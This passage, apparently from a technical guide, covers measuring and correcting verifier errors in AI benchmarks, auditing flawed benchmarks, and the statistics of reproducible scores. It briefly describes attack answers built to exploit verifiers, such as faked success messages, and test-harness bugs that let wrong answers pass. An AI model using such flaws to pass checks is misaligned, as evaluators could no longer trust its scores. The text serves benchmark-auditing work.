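Mistakes in the statements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two models on both versions. Neither model had solved any of the originals, but after the corrections DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores. In ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, the models' pass rates fell on corrected versions of statements that had been too easy.

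An AI system can also expose a weak statement by proving it. Harmonic's Aristotle system solved a weaker form of Erdős Problem 124 than Paul Erdős had intended, and people noticed the error only after the system found a trivial proof. The proof was correct but did not settle the original question.

The software around the kernel can fail as well. Before version 4.20.0, Lean had a bug that let one command report success even though the kernel had not checked a proof. At least three published solutions from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. An evaluator can guard against such errors by using a corrected version of Lean and listing the axioms each proof relies on.

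Finding mistranslations is harder to automate. Programs can search for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, but they cannot determine whether a consistent statement matches the original wording. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked language models to compare the statements with the original wording. On a set of 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person still had to review them. For a generated benchmark, reviewers can concentrate on the code that writes the statements, because one mistranslation there may affect every case in the task family.

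## Measuring verifier errors and their effect on scores

A faulty verifier's effect on a score depends on how often it rejects correct responses, how often it accepts wrong ones, and how many of each the model produces.

### From error rates to a measured score

Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases and gets 700 right. If the verifier accepts 86% of the correct responses and 1% of the wrong ones, it accepts 602 + 3 = 605 responses, and the model scores 60.5% instead of 70%. In general,

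m = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Here a is the model's true accuracy and m is its measured accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses it accepts. The false-rejection rate is 1 − TPR.

A second model gets only 650 cases right, but it writes its answers in a form that suits the verifier, which accepts 97% of its correct responses:

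| Model | True accuracy | TPR | FPR | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 86% | 1% | 60.5% |
| Second | 65% | 97% | 1% | 63.4% |

The second model is 5 points worse but scores 2.9 points higher. Both acceptance rates are within the range Huang and colleagues measured on mathematics, and Xin found a wider range on equivalent rewrites.

The ranking cannot reverse in this way if the verifier has the same two error rates for both models. Subtracting one model's formula from the other's then gives

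m₁ − m₂ = (TPR − FPR) × (a₁ − a₂)

Statisticians call the factor TPR − FPR Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. With a J of 0.85, a true lead of 5 points shrinks to 4.25 points in the measured scores. The order is still right on average, but detecting the difference takes more cases.

A verifier can distort scores even if its error rates are the same for every model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that false acceptances and false rejections cancel when a model's true accuracy is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). Models below that accuracy score too high, and models above it score too low. In the paper's example, a language model acting as the verifier accepts 90% of correct responses (TPR) and 30% of wrong ones (FPR), so the errors cancel at 75%. A model with a true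 accuracy of 40% would score 54%, and one with 90% would score 84%, shrinking the gap between them from 50 points to 30. For the rule-based verifier that accepts 86% of correct responses and 1% of wrong ones, the errors cancel at 6.7%, so almost every score is too low.

### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for a gives a correction:

a = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the first model this is (0.605 − 0.01) / (0.86 − 0.01), or 70%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the same formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

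The correction is exact only if the evaluator knows the two error rates. In practice, people have to label a sample of responses to estimate them, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as approximately

[m(1 − m)/n + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

where n is the number of cases in the evaluation, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong responses in the labelled sample. The first term is the ordinary uncertainty from having a limited number of cases. The other two come from estimating the error rates. Dividing by J² magnifies all three.

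*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses methods that avoid this division by using human labels to estimate what share of accepted responses and what share of rejected responses are correct. Of the first model's 605 accepted responses, 602 are correct, or 99.5%. Of its 395 rejected responses, 98 are correct, or 24.8%. Weighting each share by the fraction of responses that received that verdict gives an overall score of 0.605 × 99.5% + 0.395 × 24.8%, which is again 70%.

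The difference in precision can be large. The table assumes a true accuracy of 70%, 1,000 cases and 200 human labels, 100 from each group that the method needs. The second verifier has the error rates that one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey measured for a language model on MATH-500. The figures are standard errors, the typical size of the error due to chance:

| Verifier | Uncorrected score | Correction formula | Labels by verdict |
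|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 86%, FPR 1% | 1.5 points | 3.4 points | 2.1 points |
| TPR 83.8%, FPR 33.6% | 1.5 points | 6.5 points | 2.9 points |

The uncorrected scores have the smallest standard errors, but they are biased by 9.5 points and 1.3 points. If the evaluator ignored the verifier and had people label 200 of the model's responses chosen at random, the standard error would be 3.2 points. The correction formula gives a slightly larger standard error than that with the good verifier and one twice as large with the poor verifier. The formula saves work only if the evaluator can label one sample and reuse the error rates for many models.

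### When the error rates differ between models

Reusing the rates is risky because they may differ for the next model. Suppose the evaluator estimates a TPR of 86% from the first model's responses and applies it to the second. The second model's corrected score becomes (0.634 − 0.01) / 0.85, or 73.4%, although its true accuracy is 65%. Its false lead grows from 2.9 points to 3.4.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. Fiedler compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with Mistral Large judging the answers. Each figure is Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

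| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Correction, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Verdicts adjusted with each model's own labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

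In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The shared correction made the result more misleading, with an interval that excluded the true value. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Only the method in the last row, one of those Chen and colleagues studied, put the better model clearly ahead, and it still overstated the lead.

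Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, and treating a clear difference between models as a warning. This warning can fail to appear. In the mathematics result, the difference in J could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead over an equally good model. These judges were far weaker than a rule-based verifier with a stored answer, so errors of this size are unlikely on a well-made generated benchmark. However, a modest difference in error rates is enough to reverse a close comparison.

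Verifier error rates vary partly because of differences in writing style. Problem difficulty also matters, as Huang and colleagues' results for strong models suggested. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. The same verifier caught 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. An error rate measured on an older model may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on a newer one.

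### Credit for a well-formatted wrong answer

The formula assumes that each response earns either 0 or 1. InternBootcamp's verifiers can also give a little credit for format, and the library's own Game24 example sets this credit to 0.1. Suppose a model gets 40% of its cases right, gives wrong but well-formatted answers to 55%, and gives unreadable answers to the other 5%. Its mean score is

0.40 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.455

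A reader who takes this mean score for the share of correct answers will overestimate that share by 5.5 points. Another model that got 44% of cases right and ran out of tokens on the rest would have a mean score of 0.44, so it would rank lower than the first model even though it solved more cases.

Format credit has the same effect on the average as falsely accepting 10% of well-formatted wrong answers. It helps weak models most, since a model that solves 95% of cases can gain at most half a point from it. Unlike a real false acceptance, it is easy to remove, because the evaluator can set the credit to zero and rescore the saved responses. Format credit is mainly useful in training, where it gives a model that never solves a problem some signal to learn from.

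### Which way verifiers err

Rules, test programs and language models each have a reputation for a certain kind of mistake. From their 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that this is only roughly right, and that the direction depends more on what the verifier checks and who wrote it:

| Kind of verifier | Usual mistake | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that compare an answer with a reference | rejects correct answers | 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances on MATH-500 |
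| Language model that judges an answer | accepts wrong answers | 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections on MATH-500 |
| Existing tests for a program | accepts wrong programs | a search found a wrong repair that passed on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks |
| Tests written by a language model | rejects correct programs | 61.9% of one set of tests were defective and rejected the reference repair |
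| Rules that check a substitute property | accepts wrong answers | one model passed up to 74% of hard train puzzles by listing labels |

The percentages measure different things, so they do not form a ranking. The 28.5%, for instance, comes from deliberately searching for a wrong repair that would pass. An ordinary model's wrong repairs will pass less often.

The table has exceptions even within a row. AceMath-7B-RM, a language model trained to score mathematical answers, was strict in one study, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a verifier is lenient because it is a language model. Using several language models as judges does not necessarily reduce errors, because they tend to make the same mistakes. One study in the survey estimated that nine leading models provide about as much information as two independent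 votes.

Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of the errors because the studies used such different models and standards. The survey is therefore most useful for deciding what to test first. Rules that match answers would be tested first on correct answers in unusual forms, while a simulator or a check on a substitute property would be tested first on wrong answers that meet the program's criteria.

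### Six checks for a verifier

A verifier is a program, so its designer can test it before any model takes the benchmark. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe six checks for this purpose, which they applied to the official verifiers of 267 tasks from existing benchmarks for agents (models that use tools to carry out a task).

The checks need answers with known labels, so Yin and colleagues wrote answers for every task and labelled each one as right or wrong before running the verifier. Their final collection has 4,993 answers to 222 tasks. It contains one reference solution per task, 1,344 other valid solutions, 2,629 ordinary errors such as unfinished work or a slightly wrong value, and 798 attacks meant to exploit the verifier, for example by faking a success message.

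The same checks work for a Game24 verifier. In the examples below, the numbers are 3, 3, 8 and 8 and the target is 24:

| Check | What the designer does | In Game24 |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | runs the verifier on every labelled answer and compares the verdict with the label | `8 / (3 - 8/3)` must pass and `3 * 8` must fail |
| Repeatability | runs it again from the same starting state | both verdicts must stay the same |
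| Provenance | links each verdict to the exact answer and verifier version | the log identifies the version that rejected `3 * 8` |
| Consistent labels | looks for identical inputs with opposite labels | the same expression for the same case cannot be both right and wrong |
| Trivial verifiers | tries verifiers that accept everything, reject everything, or accept only the reference solution | the collection needs a wrong answer, a right one, and a right one in another form |
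| Mutation | removes or changes one of the verifier's own checks | without the check on the numbers, `3 * 8` must pass |

Replay, repeatability and provenance test the verifier and its records, while the other three mainly test the collection of answers. In mutation, one of those three, the designer changes the verifier, for example by deleting the check on which numbers occur. If no verdict changes, no answer in the collection depends on that check, so a fault in it could go unnoticed. Yin and colleagues made 1,410 such changes across their 222 tasks, and the labelled answers exposed every one.

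When a verdict and a label disagree in the replay, either could be wrong, and someone has to check the task's instructions to decide which. Both can also be wrong when they agree. If the designer believes that Game24 allows each number to appear twice, the verifier and the labels will share the mistake and all six checks will pass. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It is a good reason to have someone other than the verifier's author write some of the labelled answers, working only from the prompt.

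### Defects in established benchmarks

The checks led Yin and colleagues to discard 45 of the 267 tasks because of faults in the original benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks discarded | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 35 | the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | a browser that failed to start counted as evidence that a web page was safe |
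| Terminal-Bench | 1 | repeated runs on the same answer gave opposite verdicts |
| BFCL, a test of function calls | 5 | the answer key contradicted the stated rules on optional arguments |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | the software misread test output and gave full marks to an empty report |

These 37 tasks were all the Terminal-Bench tasks in the initial collection, so the final collection has none. At least 39 of the 45 faults could let a wrong answer through, but 35 of the tasks share one bug in one program, so they count as only one piece of evidence that official verifiers are usually too lenient. The audit also does not show how many points any model gained, because a skipped test helps only a model whose answer would have failed it.

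These bugs lie outside the part of the verifier that decides what counts as correct. Even a careful review of the tests for a Terminal-Bench task would have missed the bug, because it was in the code that reads the test results. Trying two simple answers on the verifier would have exposed several of these bugs: one that does nothing, which should always fail, and one that makes the tests crash or skip, which should never earn a point.

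### Verifiers written by language models

Libraries such as InternBootcamp rely on language models to write most of their verifiers, so it matters how well models do this. After removing the faulty tasks, Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write a verifier for each of the remaining 222. The models received the instructions and the environment but no labelled answers. Results for five of them, all running in the same agent software, were:

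| Model | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 0.54 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.53 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 0.11 |

Every model's verifiers were better at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting correct ones. Across all 19 models, verifiers accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of correct answers and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong ones. A missing or crashed verifier counts against both figures, but verifiers explicitly rejected most of the correct answers that were not accepted.

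Most false rejections come from verifiers that reject everything, so the averages make a typical verifier look stricter than it is. In a separate batch of 222 verifiers written by GPT-6-astra, between 68 and 75 rejected every answer to their task, and these accounted for more than 93% of all false rejections. A benchmark built from all 222 would give usable scores on many tasks and a meaningless zero on about a third.

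One of these verifiers checked how an agent handles a customer's credit-card request. GPT-6-astra's list of permitted operations left out a harmless query that the instructions allow. All nine correct answers used the query, so the verifier rejected them all. For a shopping task, GPT-6-astra's list of words for recognizing office items left out "headphones", and that verifier also rejected all nine correct answers.

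The models tested their own verifiers before submitting them, but often with answers that shared the verifier's mistaken assumption. In other cases they used up their permitted test runs and submitted a verifier that had never accepted anything. Raising GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort did not solve the problem and changed J by at most about 0.01 overall.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also found that model-written verifiers err mainly by rejecting correct solutions. Several people worked on both papers, so this is not fully independent support. Verifier accuracy also depended heavily on the software around the model. With the same model, GLM-5.2, agreement with the official verdicts on one benchmark ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 across seven agent programs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team's own program, which tells the model exactly what evidence the verifier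 will receive, reached 0.79.

Wrongly rejected answers should be easier to avoid and detect in a generated reasoning benchmark. In VerifierBench, the models' verifiers accepted an average of 79.2% of correct answers when checking function calls, compared with 27.7% when judging the state of a whole environment. Puzzle answers are more like function calls, since they are short and have a fixed structure. The generator or a solver can also supply a correct answer for every case, and testing a verifier on just one of these answers will catch it if it rejects everything.

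### Checking verdicts on real responses

Labelled answers can show that a verifier makes a certain mistake, but not how often the mistake occurs in practice. Measuring that frequency requires a person to judge a sample of real responses without seeing the verifier's verdicts on them.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, tested their verifier, which compares the output of a model-written program with that of existing scientific software, in several stages. They first altered correct outputs in controlled ways, such as moving a number by 0.99 or 1.01 times the permitted tolerance. They then adjusted the verifier until it accepted all 7,065 valid variations and rejected all 28,808 invalid ones.

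A perfect result on the cases used to adjust the verifier is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones, so the team stopped changing it and wrote 1,200 more cases from 100 different tasks. On these, the verifier accepted 3 of 800 invalid outputs and rejected 6 of 400 valid ones. People who could not see the verdicts reviewed 200 of the new cases and agreed with the verifier on 98.0%.

The overall false-rejection rate was 1.5%, but all six false rejections were among the 24 valid outputs that described three-dimensional shapes. The verifier rejected a quarter of those and none of the other 376. Errors can be similarly concentrated in a benchmark with many task families. One broken verifier among 100 families barely affects the average error rate, but it can reduce the score for its own family to zero.

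Reviewers need to sample rejected responses as well as accepted ones. For *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a mathematician among the authors reviewed 101 proposed counterexamples that the verifier had accepted and 76 that it had rejected, and found two mistakes in each group. Both false rejections came from faults outside the verifier's code. In one, the prompt gave the model a name for a matrix that the verifier did not recognize. In the other, the case was faulty because the altered statement was still true, and the model had correctly answered that no counterexample existed. The model lost a point each time, and a test of the verifier alone would have missed both faults.

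The two mistakes among 76 rejections mean that 2.6% of the rejected responses in the sample were correct. This differs from the false-rejection rate, which is the share of all correct responses that are rejected. The first model in the example at the start of this section has a false-rejection rate of 14%, but 24.8% of its rejected responses are correct. The sample is also small, so the true share of rejected responses that are correct could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 9%. Even a sample with no mistakes would leave some doubt, as it did in the expert audit of VeRA.

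### InternBootcamp's filter

Labelling answers by hand for 1,000 task families takes a lot of work. Li and colleagues instead used a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to filter the InternBootcamp families that DeepSeek-R1 had written. They had the smaller model attempt cases from each family and marked its responses with the family's own verifier. They dropped a family if the model scored below 3%, which suggested that the generator or verifier was wrong, or above 85%, which suggested that DeepSeek-R1 had made the task too simple.

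Li and colleagues then inspected families from each band by hand:

| Model's score | Wrong in meaning | Too simple | No obvious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 86.8% | 0% | 13.2% |
| 3% to 85% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Above 85% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Extreme scores are a good warning sign, but almost 30% of the families in the middle band, which the filter keeps, were flawed. A broken verifier can easily produce a middling score. For example, if a verifier rejects every answer that contains a fraction, and half of the correct answers contain one, a model that solves everything will score 50% and the family will pass the filter.

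After this and other steps, such as removing duplicates, Li and colleagues kept 704 families for their training experiments. If 29.4% of those were flawed, about 207 families would be. The real number may be lower because the later steps probably removed some flawed families.

The filter also selects families according to what one model can do. About one in eight of the families below 3% had no obvious errors, so some were probably valid tasks that were too hard for a 32-billion-parameter model from early 2025. Dropping them removes the cases most likely to separate stronger models. The filter also drops very easy families, although correct ones can be used to check that a model understands the format. The filter model's average on the remaining families would mean little, since the selection keeps it away from both 0% and 100%.

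Using related models for both jobs adds another risk. The filter model learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the two may get some rules wrong in the same way. When they do, the filter model's wrong answers will match the faulty verifier and the score will look normal. A filter model from another developer would make this less likely.

These flaw rates do not apply to Bootcamp-Eval, the benchmark Li and colleagues published, which has 9,232 cases from 118 human-curated task families. Those families may still contain mistakes, but the figure of almost 30% comes only from the automatically written families.

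It is better to use the filter to decide which families to review first. A person should review a family before anyone deletes it if every model scores near zero on it or if a weak model beats a strong one.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI used model results in this way in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the software-repair benchmark whose containers held traces of the answers. An automatic filter used the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Software agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task, and their judgments gave 249, or 34.1%.

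The faults fell into four main groups, and each has a counterpart in a puzzle benchmark:

| Fault in SWE-Bench Pro | Counterpart in Game24 |
|---|---|
| Tests require details that the prompt does not mention | the verifier accepts only one way of writing the solution |
| The prompt leaves out a requirement that nobody could infer | the prompt does not say to use each number exactly once |
| Tests do not cover the whole request | the verifier checks the value but not the numbers |
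| The prompt points to the wrong behaviour | the prompt states a different target from the one in the case |

The engineers found incomplete tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found them in only 4.1%. Incomplete tests are easy to miss because an incomplete repair can pass them without any visible error. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher than both counts.

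An outside audit gives similar results. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a review of the whole set and estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Some tests required the original programmers' exact class names. The 15% to 24% range is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it excludes tasks that are too easy to pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped it from its rankings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

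The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's two counts put the share of sound tasks at 72.6% and 65.9%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers' lower count is right. Some of those passes probably came from incomplete tests, and others may have come from memorized answers. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI's earlier audit of that benchmark, reported that models which had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass tests with unstated requirements. Such a test rejects correct work from a model that has not seen the requirement but accepts it from one that has. The false-rejection rate therefore differs between the two models, and applying the same correction to both scores cannot restore their order.

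## From verdicts to a reproducible score

The score is the fraction of responses that the verifier marks correct. Whether other people get the same score depends on which parts of the evaluation they repeat.

### Four claims of reproducibility

A team that calls its score reproducible may be making any of four claims:

| Claim | What other people repeat | What the team must publish |
|---|---|---|
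| Rescoring gives the same verdicts | the verifier only | the cases, the raw responses, and the verifier with its settings |
| A rerun gives a similar score | the model run and the verifier, on the same cases | the cases, the exact prompts, the model version, the run settings and the verifier |
| Fresh cases give a similar score | all four programs, with a new random seed | everything for a rerun, plus the generator, its settings and the prompt template |
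| An independent implementation agrees | the verifier, after writing their own version | the cases, the raw responses and a full statement of the rules |

Splitting a benchmark into four programs makes rescoring almost fully reproducible, at least with a rule-based verifier. The split also makes it practical to test the claims about fresh cases and independent implementations. It helps much less with reruns, which depend on the model and the software around it.

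ArgGYM, the benchmark about conclusions that new information can overturn, shows how these checks differ. Deveci and colleagues first ran their verifier on the stored reference answers to all 1,440 frozen cases, and every answer passed. That check used PyArg, the same logic software as the original scoring, so it could not reveal a mistake in PyArg. They therefore repeated the logic in Arg2P, a separately written program, and got the same status for every claim in 11,400 sets of arguments.

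The two programs differ in one convention. PyArg treats two rules with the same content as one rule, while Arg2P keeps them separate. This difference could have affected 625 of 17,640 archived responses. When the team rescored those 625 with Arg2P, three verdicts changed, all from wrong to right.

The paper also tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on fresh cases. The model solved 20.8% of the frozen set and 20.4% of another 1,440 cases from the same generators. Elsewhere the paper reports 22.4% for the model on the frozen set, presumably from a separate run. If so, the score varied more between runs on the frozen set than between the two sets of cases.

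### How far chance can move a score

To judge whether two scores are similar, an evaluator needs to know how much they would differ by chance. If a model answers n unrelated cases and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 50% on 30 cases has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or 9.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 32% to 68%. If a second team draws 30 fresh cases, the difference between the two teams' scores has a standard error of 12.9 points, so a second score of 65% would be no reason to suspect a mistake. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of one score falls to 1.6 points.

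The standard error formula is unreliable for very high and very low scores. A model that solves all 30 cases gets a standard error of zero, although it could still fail the next one. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, gives a range of 89% to 100% here.

### More cases or more repeats

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two causes of chance variation. Cases differ in difficulty, so a score depends on which cases the generator happened to draw. The model may also answer the same case correctly once and wrongly the next time. If V_c is the variance between cases, V_a is the average variance between repeated answers to one case, and the model answers each case K times, then

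standard error = √((V_c + V_a/K)/n)

The number of repeats, K, divides only V_a, whereas the number of cases, n, divides everything. Miller's example is a model whose chance of success is spread evenly over the cases, from 0% on the hardest to 100% on the easiest. V_c is then 1/12 and V_a is 1/6, which gives:

| Cases | Answers per case | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 9.1 points |
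| 30 | 10 | 300 | 5.8 points |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 5.3 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.9 points |

Scoring one answer to each of 300 cases gives half the standard error of scoring ten answers to each of 30 cases. With only 30 cases, the standard error cannot fall below 5.3 points however many times each case is repeated, because repeats cannot show whether those 30 are easier than the generator's usual cases. An evaluator using a 30-problem contest is limited to those problems, but a generator can produce 300 cases as easily as 30.

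Repeats do help with a claim about a rerun. If both teams use the same 30 cases, V_c drops out, and the standard error of one team's score is 7.5 points with one answer per case and 2.4 with ten. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the spread between random seeds on a fixed set of problems, so it understates the uncertainty about other problems. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy".

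Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 as a way to remove V_a. Suppose that at temperature 0 the model in the example always solves the cases it used to solve more than half the time, and always fails the others. V_a falls to zero, but V_c rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error for 30 cases is 9.1 points again, and repeats can no longer reduce it.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that adding more cases does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from choosing one prompt, one judge model or one temperature. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small and would have to be multiplied by 1.7 to 2.5 to correct them.

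### Cases from the same generator

The simple formula assumes that success on one case is independent of success on another. Cases from one generator usually violate this assumption. A model that can solve Sudoku tends to solve most of the Sudoku cases, so the hundredth Sudoku adds much less information than the first case of a new type of puzzle. Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster.

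If every cluster has m cases and the correlation between two cases in the same cluster is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Bootcamp-Eval has 9,232 cases from 118 task families, an average of 78 per family. Treating the cases as independent gives a standard error of 0.52 percentage points at a score of 50%. If the families are equal in size and cases within a family have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is about 4.1 times as large, or 2.1 points. The 9,232 cases then give the same precision as about 560 independent ones.

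Li and colleagues took 100 cases from each of 87 families but only 532 in total from the 31 cryptography families, and this imbalance raises the estimated standard error to about 2.3 points. The estimate assumes a correlation of 0.2. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 between variants of the same simple question. Cases from the same task family could be more strongly correlated. If a model solved either all or none of the cases in each family, the standard error would be about 5.1 points.

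Money is better spent on new task families than on more cases from the same generators, which barely reduce the standard error. With a correlation of 0.2 and equal family sizes, doubling Bootcamp-Eval to 18,464 cases leaves the standard error at 2.1 points, while cutting the benchmark to ten cases per family raises the error only to 2.4.

Whether to include this extra uncertainty depends on the claim. The 2.1 points apply if the 118 families represent a wider range of reasoning tasks. If the claim is only that fresh cases from the same 118 generators would give a similar score, the families are fixed and only variation within them matters. The standard error is then 0.47 points, slightly less than the simple formula gives. A team could report either figure, as long as it explains which claim the figure supports.

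Real benchmarks show effects of this size. In 2024 Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that clustered standard errors come out too small when there are few clusters, and that evaluations often draw on only two to ten sources. It proposes estimating the variation between sources from earlier results instead.

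### Comparing models on the same cases

Two models that answer the same cases share the luck of the draw. If the cases happen to be hard, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes less than either score. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference on each case. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 unrelated cases, with these results:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
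|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 580 | 120 |
| Model A wrong | 90 | 210 |

Model A scores 70% and model B 67%, a difference of 3 points. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of cases gives a standard error of 2.1 points for the difference and an interval from −1.1 to 7.1 points. The paired calculation, which depends on the 210 cases where exactly one model was right, gives a standard error of 1.4 points and an interval from 0.2 to 5.8, so model A's lead is statistically significant.

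This gain is typical. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about as large as that of one model's score. By this rule and Miller's sample-size formula, an evaluator comparing two models that score near 70% needs about 1,800 unrelated cases for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, and about 16,500 for a 1-point difference.

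Sampling repeated answers to each question helps more when comparing two models on the same questions than when scoring one model. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation between questions cancels, and most of what remains is variation between repeated answers. Wang's measurements on MATH-500 imply that averaging many answers per question would more than halve the standard error of a typical difference between models. If a generator can supply new cases, a new case is still at least as useful as a repeated answer, because it reduces both kinds of variation.

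Comparing many models on a leaderboard can also produce false differences by chance. ArgGYM's results cover 42 combinations of model and reasoning setting, or 861 pairs. If all 42 were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would still produce about 43 false differences on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six open models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about which of two models is better are reliable only if the analysis accounts for both the number of comparisons and the fact that the models answered the same questions.

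Pairing is the main reason to use a frozen set, but the cases may enter training data once they are public, or influence developers in less direct ways. Deveci and colleagues used a model's scores on the frozen set to choose which kinds of case to train it on, so they used a separate set of 1,440 cases as the main test of the trained model.

A team comparing several models at once can get both fresh cases and a paired comparison by drawing a new set, keeping it private, and giving it to every model. If a new model arrives months later, when the old cases are public, the team can draw another set and run both the new model and at least one earlier model on it to keep the comparison paired.

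An evaluator can test for leaked cases by running the same model on an old frozen set and a fresh set. If the model scores 80% on 1,000 frozen cases and 70% on 1,000 fresh ones, the 10-point gap is about five standard errors, ignoring any clustering. Before attributing the gap to memorization, the evaluator should check that the current generator still reproduces the frozen cases from their recorded random seeds, because a changed generator could also cause a gap by producing harder cases.

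### One attempt, any attempt or every attempt

When a model answers each case several times, the results can become a score in three ways. Mean accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. `pass@k` is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and `pass^k` is the chance that all k succeed. If a model gives n answers to a case and c of them are right, the estimates for that case are

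pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. With six answers and k = 4, there are 15 ways to choose four of them, and the estimates are:

| Right answers out of 6 | Mean accuracy | At least one of 4 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
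| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three scores can rank two models differently. A model that always solves half the cases and never solves the rest gets 50% on all three. A model with a 50% chance of solving each case on any attempt also has a mean accuracy of 50%, but over four attempts it solves 94% of cases at least once and only 6% in all four.

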